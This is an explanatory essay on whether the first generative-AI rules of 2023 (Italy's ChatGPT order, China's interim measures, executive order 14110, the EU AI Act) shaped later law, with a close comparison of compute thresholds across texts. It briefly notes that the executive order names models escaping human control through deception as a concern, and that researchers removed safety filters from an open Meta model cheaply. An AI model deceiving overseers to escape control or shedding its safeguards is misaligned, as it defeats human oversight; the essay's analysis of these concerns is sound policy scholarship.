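# Path dependence in AI regulation since the generative AI policies of 2023

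## What governments did about generative AI in 2023

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Governments began writing rules specifically for it in 2023, after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within about a year of the release, Italy had issued an emergency order against ChatGPT, China had adopted a national regulation, the US president had signed an executive order, and companies and governments had exchanged several sets of voluntary promises. Legislators in Brussels, Ottawa and Washington were working on more ambitious laws, which moved more slowly. Some of these measures still apply in December 2026, others do not, and parts of a few have reappeared elsewhere. Path dependence is a term from economics and political science for processes in which the order of events affects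 the outcome. The question here is whether the early measures shaped the later ones, or whether governments would have arrived at much the same rules anyway.

### The technology and its spread

Before ChatGPT, regulators had dealt mostly with predictive AI, such as systems that help a bank decide on a loan or an employer sort job applications. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, distinguish these from generative systems by how developers build them. A predictive model learns one task from examples with known answers, such as old loan files that record who repaid. A generative language model learns by filling in words blanked out at random in ordinary text. This is its only task at this stage, but doing it well requires an internal representation of language that is also useful for many other tasks, such as drafting contracts, writing code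 and telling children's stories.

A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses without building a new one each time. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that legislators settled on a definition with two main parts: the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into a variety of products.

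"Frontier model" is the narrower term. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) traces it to a white paper that Anderljung, Korinek and others published in July 2023. There it meant a highly capable foundation model that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. The phrase now usually means one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, whether or not it is dangerous.

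ChatGPT let anyone use a foundation model for free through a text box. The bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch (Hu, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). By December, ChatGPT alone had about that many, and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

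Several governments had already proposed or issued AI rules before this growth. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, classifying AI systems by the risk of their uses. Gstrein and colleagues point out that a system without a specific purpose is hard to classify this way. Canada's government put an AI bill before Parliament in June 2022. On 25 November 2022, five days before the launch of ChatGPT, China's internet regulator issued rules requiring providers of "deep synthesis" services to disclose and label synthetic content. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, uses the Chinese case to argue that being first is not always best, since the technology made the rules and even their vocabulary outdated within months.

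The measures of 2023 were the first that governments adopted or redrafted with ChatGPT in mind, but those in the EU, Canada and China built on earlier rules or proposals.

### The measures

| Date in 2023 | Measure | Issuer | Binding? | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Order against ChatGPT | Italy's data protection authority | Yes, as a temporary order | OpenAI had to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy and report on its remedies within 20 days |
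| 10 July, in force 15 August | Interim Measures for generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies | Yes | Providers had to answer for the content their services generate, secure lawful training data, label AI output and handle complaints |
| 21 July | Voluntary commitments | The White House and seven AI companies | No | Companies promised to test models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content |
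| 8 September | Licensing framework | US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley | No, an outline for a law | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would need a licence from a new oversight body |
| 30 October | Hiroshima code of conduct | The G7 group of industrial democracies | No | Developers should assess and reduce risks before and after release, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do |
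| 30 October | Executive order 14110 | President Joe Biden | Yes, for federal agencies and, on reporting, for developers | Developers had to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley Declaration | 28 governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit | No | Governments agreed to work together on identifying the risks of frontier AI |
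| Early November | First AI safety institutes | The UK and US governments | No power to compel companies | The institutes were to test advanced models and develop methods for doing so |
| 28 November | Amendments to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Canada's industry minister | No, a bill before Parliament | Developers of general-purpose systems would have to assess and reduce risks before putting them on the market |
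| 8 December | Political agreement on the AI Act | Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states | Not until the law took effect | Developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |

Only three of these ten measures placed legal duties on AI companies in 2023, and all three relied on powers the governments already had. Italy used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cites the country's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law as its basis in its first article. President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950. Using existing powers let the three governments act quickly, but it limited what the measures could cover. A data protection authority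 can act on personal data, for example, but has no mandate to assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' personal data and chat queries, Italy's data protection authority opened an urgent investigation. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the authority's four findings. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its algorithms on personal data. ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. The authority's order limited data processing, though the press called it a ban, and OpenAI itself then blocked access from Italy.

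Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement issued on 12 April 2023, gives the conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, add an age gate, stop claiming that a contract with users justified the training, and offer people tools to correct or erase false statements about themselves, including some tools for people who had never used ChatGPT. The authority also wanted a plan by 31 May for a real age-verification system, which OpenAI was to have running by 30 September. The service returned on 28 April. Nearly all of these conditions concern the people who use the chatbot or whom it describes, rather than the capabilities of the underlying model.

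China's regulation also focuses on the service, but adds political control. Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* describes it as the country's first binding regulation on generative AI, issued after a public consultation on an earlier draft closed in May. It covers services offered to the public in China. Providers must keep generated content in line with "socialist core values". Asia Growth Partners' *Generative AI Services Interim Measures* adds that they must protect privacy and prevent discrimination in algorithms and training data. The 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" still applied to labelling, because Article 12 of the Interim Measures tells providers to label images and video as those rules prescribe. Neuillé therefore goes too far in taking the change from "deep synthesis" to "generative AI" in the title as a sign that the older rules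 were obsolete.

Policymakers in the United States and at the international meetings focused on the models themselves. The Bletchley signatories, including China and the United States, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Executive order 14110 required developers of models larger than any then in existence to tell the federal government about their plans, how they would protect the models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to bring out dangerous behaviour. Anderljung and Korinek welcomed the order but noted that if the Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what the government could do. A licensing regime like the one the two senators outlined would have closed that gap, and Anderljung and Korinek also recommended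 licensing, at least for the release of frontier models.

### Measuring a model by its computation

A rule for frontier models has to define which models it covers. One way is to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Training computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, more than anyone had yet used to train a model. EU negotiators set it a tenth as high, at 10^25, which was roughly the level of the most powerful models at the time.

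Regulating AI by computation and model size has been controversial from the beginning. Wang and Barocas argue that regulators rely on these measures because general-purpose models have so little else in common across their uses. They say both are easy to define and measure but correspond poorly to the harms people worry about, and that the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They think governments should regulate applications and their effects instead. Anderljung and Korinek partly agree, writing that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

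They still want rules at the level of the model, because developers and regulators often learn late what a model can do and cannot easily withdraw it once it is released. Researchers had wide access to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, for nine months before anyone discovered that asking it to think step by step made it markedly more effective. Researchers also removed the safety filters from one of Meta's openly released models for less than $200. The objection from Wang and Barocas seems strongest for harms that depend on the setting, such as a biased hiring tool, where a regulator can learn almost nothing from the model's size. It is weaker for a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards, because the people most likely to misuse it are the least likely to follow rules on its use.

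### Lasting, and lasting because of coming first

Persistence means that a measure survives, whatever the reason. Path dependence is the narrower causal claim that an early choice makes later departures from it harder, so that order and timing affect the outcome. Suppose two people have each kept the same e-mail address for twenty years. One compares providers every January and still finds the old one best. The other has disliked the service for years, but the bank, the doctor and every old friend write to that address, and each account that depends on it makes moving harder. Both addresses have persisted, but only the second is a case of path dependence, because that person would probably be stuck with a rival provider if they had signed up there first.

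A duty to test AI models before release might last because each new government looks at the problem afresh and reaches the same answer, or because companies have already hired the staff and later laws refer to the duty. The record since 2023 raises the question of which measures lasted and, because these two cases look alike from a distance, the harder question of whether they lasted because they came first. It also raises the question of how regulators have responded to chatbots, which set off the activity of 2023 and are now used by hundreds of millions of people, including children.

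Each measure falls into one of four categories. It is *kept* if its main requirements still apply in much the same form as in 2023. It is *reworked* if the requirements survive but their scope, strength or legal basis has changed. It is *dropped* if it has lapsed or been repealed and nothing with the same content has replaced it. It is *dropped and revived* if the requirements disappeared and then returned, from the same government or another.

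These labels fit single demands better than whole documents. President Donald Trump revoked executive order 14110 in January 2025, but its figure of 10^26 operations reappeared in a California statute that September. The Italian authority lifted its order within a month because OpenAI had met the immediate conditions, so labelling the order "dropped" would be misleading. Each of the authority's demands, above all the age check, can be followed from 2023 onwards.

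## Theory: how an early rule can shape later ones, and how to test for it

By studying rival technologies, economists worked out how an early choice can decide a later outcome. In many markets, growth brings its own limits. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of Norway, which has only so many good sites for hydroelectric dams. Once engineers have used the best ones, further dams cost more, and oil keeps a share of the market. A social network, by contrast, has what economists call increasing returns, because each new user makes it more attractive to the next.

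Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars all arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road, with no preference between them. At first people drive on both sides, but once one side happens to get well ahead, drivers do better by joining it, and eventually everyone does. The winning side may be the worse one in the long run. By then, small payments to drivers for switching will probably not change anything. Nobody could have predicted the result from drivers' preferences, and a small accident, such as a dog running into the road, may have decided it.

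Arthur then builds a model in which buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some buyers prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose that a buyer who prefers A would get 10 from A and 6 from B if nobody had adopted either, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. This buyer still takes A when B is three adopters ahead. When B is five ahead, even this buyer takes B, so everyone chooses B from then on and its lead keeps growing. This is lock-in, the state in which the burden of switching to an alternative is more than almost anyone will accept.

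If every buyer prefers A to begin with, A wins whatever order the buyers arrive in, even with increasing returns. Likewise, a rule that every government would have chosen anyway would have spread regardless of who adopted it first.

### The advantage of going first, in numbers

The Pólya urn is a simple model of how much an early event can matter. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After thousands of draws, the share of red balls settles near a fixed value. With this starting mix, that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

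The expected final share of red always equals the current share. If r of the n balls are red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability r/n, so the expected share afterwards is (r + r/n)/(n + 1), which simplifies to r/n. Before the first draw, the expected final share is 1/2. One red draw leaves two red balls out of three and raises it to 2/3. Ten red draws in a row leave eleven out of twelve and raise it to 11/12. Such a run has a 1 in 11 chance, compared with 1 in 1,024 for ten heads in a row with a fair coin, because each red draw makes the next one more likely.

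Later draws barely change the share of red balls. If the urn holds 100 balls and 50 are red, another red draw raises the share from 50% to about 50.5% (51 out of 101). Whatever the mix, one draw at this stage moves the share by less than one percentage point.

In this comparison, each ball is a law, and each draw is a legislature copying an existing law. The first few legislatures largely decide what the rest will do, even if they chose for trivial reasons. The comparison is imperfect because legislatures do not copy at random, some laws attract far more imitators than others, and a government can repeal a law, whereas nobody can take a ball out of the urn.

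Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, points out that the urn depends on which draws have occurred but not on their order. The sequences red-blue-blue and blue-blue-red each have a probability of 1/12 and leave the same urn, so anyone who counts the balls can forecast as well as someone who watched every draw. Real histories often depend on order as well, so the urn models early advantage well but is a poor model of sequence.

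Page also argues that path dependence does not require increasing returns. Limited money, space or time can produce it, because choosing one thing crowds out another. Page's example, drawn from the political scientist Jacob Hacker, is American health insurance. Wage controls during the Second World War stopped firms from raising pay but let them offer benefits, so employers began to provide health cover. Unions and workers came to expect it, and companies formed to supply it. Similarly, a committee that spends a whole session on one AI bill may have no time for a rival bill.

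### Why politics is prone to it

Arthur later named four conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) builds on the work of the economic historian Douglass North and finds all four in political institutions. A developer has all four reasons to resist a new reporting format if it has paid for a reporting system, trained its staff to use it, and matched it to the demands of several governments, and if it expects the next law to look similar.

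Pierson then gives four reasons why politics is even more prone to such processes than markets.

- **Collective action.** What people achieve in politics depends mostly on what others do, and coming second may be worth nothing, so they back the option they expect others to back. Groups that would each word an AI testing duty differently may therefore unite behind the bill that already has sponsors.
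- **Dense institutions.** Laws bind people who dislike them, and those people adapt by acquiring skills and relationships that fit. A company that cannot shop around for a different AI regulator will hire compliance staff, who then have a stake in the existing duty.
- **Political authority.** People in power can change the rules in ways that give them more power. An agency that receives developers' test results gains expertise, which strengthens its case for running the next AI programme too.
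- **Complexity.** Politics has no equivalent of a price, so it is hard to tell which policy failed, and people tend to filter out evidence against what they already believe. If no disaster follows an AI testing duty, its supporters can credit the duty and its opponents can call it unnecessary.

Two further features of politics make policies hard to change. Switching policies creates immediate difficulties for politicians, while the benefits often arrive after they have left office. When an adviser urged Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, Stockman declined to waste political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers also deliberately make rules hard to reverse, because they expect their opponents to win power eventually.

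One important exception is that a government can order everyone to switch at once, which rarely happens in a market. Pierson cites Britain's move to the metric system, which he thinks worked because the main difficulty was coordinating everyone and the switch itself was fairly cheap. The exception may matter a good deal for new AI rules, since few people have yet built anything expensive around them.

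Some of Pierson's evidence supports a weaker claim than the one he makes. He cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who identified 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. The count alone cannot show whether they lasted because they had an early start or because each generation found them useful.

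### How law builds on earlier law

Courts in common law countries follow precedent, so some path dependence in law is there by design. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* distinguishes three kinds, including increasing returns and evolutionary path dependence. With increasing returns, each decision makes a similar one more likely. For example, every statute that defines frontier models by their training computation gives the next drafter a reason to do the same. In evolutionary path dependence, law changes in bursts but only within limits set by its past. A scandal may push a privacy regulator to act against a chatbot, for instance, but the regulator still has to frame the problem as one of personal data.

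Sequencing path dependence arises when several actors choose among competing options one step at a time. A made-up parliament with three equal groups shows how this can work for an AI bill.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | License developers | Make them publish test results | No rule |
| Moderates | Make them publish test results | No rule | License developers |
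| Allies of the largest developer | No rule | License developers | Make them publish test results |

The developer's allies would more readily accept a licence that keeps out competitors than a duty to reveal the developer's secrets. Licensing beats publication by two groups to one, publication beats no rule, and no rule beats licensing. Any of the three can therefore be the final result, depending on the order of the votes, even if no member changes their opinion. If the chair first puts licensing against publication, licensing wins and then loses to no rule. If the first vote is between publication and no rule, publication wins and then loses to licensing. If the first vote is between licensing and no rule, no rule wins and then loses to publication.

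Hathaway writes mainly about the common law, and she concludes that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where doing so is especially harmful. Most AI rules since 2023 come from legislatures and agencies, which have no duty to follow earlier statutes. Any influence earlier rules have on them must come from other sources, such as the convenience of copying a text or the difficulty of changing one that many others rely on.

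Bell calls this second source embeddedness. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* argues that a legal approach becomes harder to change as more of the law depends on it, especially when organisations depend on it too. For example, a definition of "frontier model" that appears only in one press release is easier to replace than one that determines who must report incidents, who pays a fee and which office employs the inspectors.

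Railway gauge is a physical parallel. EH.Net's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out that none of the early nineteenth-century equipment built for the standard gauge is still in use, yet the gauge survives. Railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the old parts around it.

### Sudden openings and gradual change

A critical juncture is a period in which several outcomes are possible and the choice among them has lasting effects. The year 2023 looks like one for AI regulation, because governments were seriously considering bans, licences, voluntary promises and doing nothing. But Pierson distinguishes the juncture from the mechanism that makes its effects last, and without such a mechanism there is no reason to call the period critical. He adds that minor events can also have lasting effects if they come at the right time, so a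 footnote in a draft may have a more lasting influence than a summit.

Capoccia describes a shift among scholars towards theories of gradual change that arises within institutions. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argue that slow and piecemeal changes can matter as much as sudden ones. They open with Britain's House of Lords, which grew out of informal thirteenth-century consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners. It later became a hereditary chamber and has outlasted the society that produced it.

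Rules can change in three ways without being repealed. In layering, lawmakers add new rules on top of old ones, as China did in 2023 when its generative AI measures left the labelling rules for "deep synthesis" in force. In drift, a rule's wording stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances change. A compute threshold written for a few very large models may later cover dozens, or miss smaller ones that have become just as capable. In conversion, officials use an old rule for a new purpose, as Italy's data protection authority did when it used a 2016 privacy law against ChatGPT.

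Layering, in which lawmakers add new rules on top of an old one, is a rival to the simplest account of path dependence, in which a rule is either locked in or removed. It also makes survival harder to judge, because a clause can keep its exact wording but lose most of its effect. The two accounts are often compatible, since lawmakers may add a layer because removing the old rule would be too difficult. In that case, the layer is a sign of path dependence. Rixen and Viola, in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, complain that scholars have stretched the term to cover everything from "the past matters" to the near impossibility of change. In the narrow sense of the term, a long history of layers does not establish path dependence without evidence that the original rule was hard to remove.

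### Is lock-in into a worse option rare?

The best-known story of path dependence concerns the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with an inferior layout because it had come first, although August Dvorak had designed a better one in the 1930s. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) traced most of the claims for Dvorak's layout to Dvorak's own writings. Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, also supervised the US Navy study usually cited as proof. Other studies found little or no advantage for Dvorak's layout.

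Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past has effects and sort those effects by the harm they do. Some persistence is harmless, such as parting one's hair on the left for life after first doing so on a whim. Some is regrettable but was unavoidable, because nobody could have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis see a market failure only when people end up with a worse option although a better one was known and within reach, and they think this is rare.

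Liebowitz and Margolis start from an example of Arthur's. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, and technology B gives only 4. After a hundred earlier adoptions, A's payoff is 20 and B's is 34. The first buyer chooses A, so does the second, and everyone misses the better result. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the owner of B could cut its price for early buyers and recover the money later, and that buyers who expect a large market would choose B from the start. Their evidence includes the home video market, where Betamax had a two-year head start but lost to VHS, whose tapes could record for longer.

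Pierson replies that the forces that move markets away from inferior options are weak in politics, because nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for a better statute. Liebowitz and Margolis largely concede the point, calling the role of path dependence in law "murkier" and noting that politics has no close equivalent of the entrepreneur who profits by selling a better solution.

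Pierson also separates explaining a result from blaming someone for it. An early choice may explain a country's current rules even if nobody could have chosen better. For example, driving on the left is no worse than driving on the right, but which side a country uses can depend on its history. An early AI rule can therefore be a case of path dependence even if it is as good as any alternative, and the argument over QWERTY does not rule this out.

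A finding about American state law is a bigger problem for the theory. Liebowitz and Margolis report that Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein studied how states adopted statutes for limited liability companies, a type of business that protects its owners from the firm's debts. The statutes tended towards uniformity, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. Much like the legislatures now writing AI laws, these legislatures had earlier texts to draw on, and they converged without simply following the first. One area of business law cannot settle the question for AI, but it is a good reason not to assume that laws are similar because they followed the earliest one.

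### Act early, or wait?

Policymakers have drawn opposite lessons from these ideas. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for acting early. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed a frontier AI bill. One of the report's eight principles is that early design choices are critical because they shape later technology and policy.

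Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as their main example. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers warned about security early on, and a 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. Bommasani and colleagues argue that by the time the internet had become a commercial network, the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

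The example is good evidence that technical standards harden, but weaker evidence that statutes do. Millions of machines had to use the same protocols to communicate, whereas two countries can trade under different AI laws. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from the internet, since developers can test a model in isolation and keep more control over its release. They also want lawmakers to be able to revise a threshold's value or replace the metric it uses. They repeat an international expert group's warning about the "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove useless but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

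The case for waiting to regulate often begins with a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma supports acting early as much as it supports waiting. Those who would wait stress the early lack of knowledge, because a legislature that acts before it understands a technology may write its misunderstanding into law.

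Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, propose a middle course between the two. They object to "one-and-done" laws that legislators pass and then leave unchanged for five or ten years. They want governments to set binding minimum standards now and keep revising them as evidence arrives. They acknowledge that this creates uncertainty for companies and gives industry more chances to capture the process. Companies also have little reason to build their operations around a rule that changes every year, so such a rule is easy to correct and perhaps easy to abolish.

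Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, sees the same tension in companies that warn against premature laws but also want stable definitions that hold across borders. Schiff notes that EU lawmakers adapted the draft AI Act to generative AI fairly quickly, but expects major changes to be harder now that it is law.

Both camps assume that early rules become hard to change. If a government can easily amend or repeal rules it adopted in a hurry, there is less reason to rush and less to fear from a bad first attempt. The later history of the 2023 measures is therefore evidence for or against this assumption.

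### Five tests

When a later rule resembles an early one, path dependence may be the reason. Five tests help distinguish path dependence from cases where the early rule merely lasted.

1. **Descent.** The later rule should come from the earlier text. Shared wording, an unusual definition or a drafter's own account can show this. Similar wording may also mean that both drafters used the same third source, such as a white paper.

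2. **A feasible alternative.** Another option must have had real support at the time, or there was no fork in the road. The licensing framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023 is a plausible candidate, while a proposal in a single journal article usually is not.

3. **Survival without its backers.** A rule that lasts only while its authors hold office may owe everything to their support. If it outlives them, something else must be keeping it in place, though that may simply be that their successors like it too.

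4. **A cost of switching.** It should be possible to name who would pay for a change and what they would pay for, such as new software, retrained inspectors or amendments to a dozen other laws. If nobody has tried to change the rule, that may show only a lack of interest.

5. **Present conditions.** Would a government starting today, with the same technology and the same politics but no earlier rule, choose the same thing? If so, the early choice may have made no difference, as on an island where every driver already prefers the right. The best evidence comes from places that never had the early rule, but these are hard to find, because late starters have usually read the laws of early ones.

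The fifth test matters most and is the hardest to apply. A rule can clearly derive from an earlier one, have beaten an alternative, been taken up by new groups and become hard to remove, and still be what almost any government would choose today. Repeals help because they show what happens when the early rule is gone. If a new president can strike out a reporting duty in a day and nobody has to rebuild anything, the duty had created little lock-in. If companies keep reporting anyway, or another legislature brings the duty back, researchers still need to find out whether they are following the old text or responding independently to the same problem.

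## Legal texts compared: computing-power thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Compute thresholds are among the easier rules to trace from one law to the next, because a later text either contains the number or doesn't. The American threshold of 10^26 operations and the EU's threshold of 10^25 both entered legal texts in late 2023. Three years later, both are still in force somewhere, although the order that introduced the American one has been revoked.

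### A temporary figure

Executive order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defines the models of concern by what they can do. A "dual-use foundation model" has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and escaping human control through deception.

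The order's threshold appears later, in the part on reporting. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would make a model subject to reporting, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and counting them kept developers from avoiding the rule simply by training a model in a whole-number format.

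The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Training runs well below full speed in practice, so a month is more realistic.

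The best-known number in American AI law was therefore temporary, and the Department of Commerce had not settled on a permanent definition when President Trump revoked the order.

### From text to text

In February 2024, about three months after the order, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of very large models write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, trace how the bill's definition of a covered model changed. The May 2024 version extended to any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. In the final version, legislators dropped the performance comparison and required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. They also included models made by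 fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on selected data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

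The Biden administration used the threshold of 10^26 operations again in January 2025, in an export-control rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the rule's requirements for "controlled models" above that threshold. In May 2025, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. New York then adopted 10^26 in its RAISE Act, and South Korea did so in the decree implementing its AI Basic Act. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which uses the same figure, a few weeks before the House draft of June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

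That draft was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In July they introduced its provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In the bill, the threshold appears as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The sponsors' explanation, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), has the intended 10^26.

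| Text | Threshold | What it triggers | Further condition | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order 14110 (2023) | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Reports to the government on training, security and red-team results | None, but a lower line of 10^23 for biological sequence data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | Cumulative training computation, in floating-point operations, "greater than 10^25" | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incidents and cybersecurity | None | In force |
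| California SB 1047, final version (2024) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Safety plans and a duty of reasonable care | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Export controls | Model weights not published | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 (2025–26) | More than 10^26 operations | Duties on safety and transparency | In California, annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Enacted in California and New York; passed by legislators in Illinois |
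| House discussion draft (June 2026) | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Duties on transparency and outside audits | Annual revenue above $50 million, or $500 million for "large" developers | Frontier provisions reintroduced as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | As in the draft, apart from the misprint | Transparency reports from all frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Large: $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: $5 billion and $10 billion | Before the House |

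LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

### What the numbers measure

The number of operations used to train a language model is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens, which are the words and parts of words that the model reads. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of six.

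The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is almost four times the EU's threshold but only 38% of the American one. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

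Computation is easy to measure and correlates strongly with ability among models of a given type, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Training a model that reaches a high threshold also costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so such a threshold automatically exempts small companies.

None of this explains why the threshold should be 10^26 operations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research finding singles out models above that level as likely to be catastrophic. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The largest model of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, which is five times the EU threshold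 and half the American threshold.

The tenfold difference between the two thresholds amounts to only about a year and a half of growth, because the computing power used in frontier training runs was increasing four- or fivefold a year.

Lawmakers also had ways to define a frontier model besides computing power, and some of these remain in the law. Under the EU's Act, systemic risk depends on "high-impact capabilities", and passing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the Act's criteria include the number of business and private users. In the United States, President Trump's executive order 14409 of June 2026 relies on capability tests. Agencies are to use classified benchmarks of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model" (Congressional Research Service,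 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers can then volunteer covered models for government review before release.

### How many models will cross the lines?

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning put the number of publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at about 30, and the number above 10^26 at 2. Pistillo and Villalobos, also using figures from the research group Epoch AI, had counted around 20 above 10^25 and none above 10^26 at the end of December 2024.

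Kumar and Manning then forecast the numbers for the end of 2028. They first projected the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 from a detailed analysis of chip supply and 6.3 from past training runs, with the lower one given three times the weight. They assumed that training released models would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest used for research and running the models.

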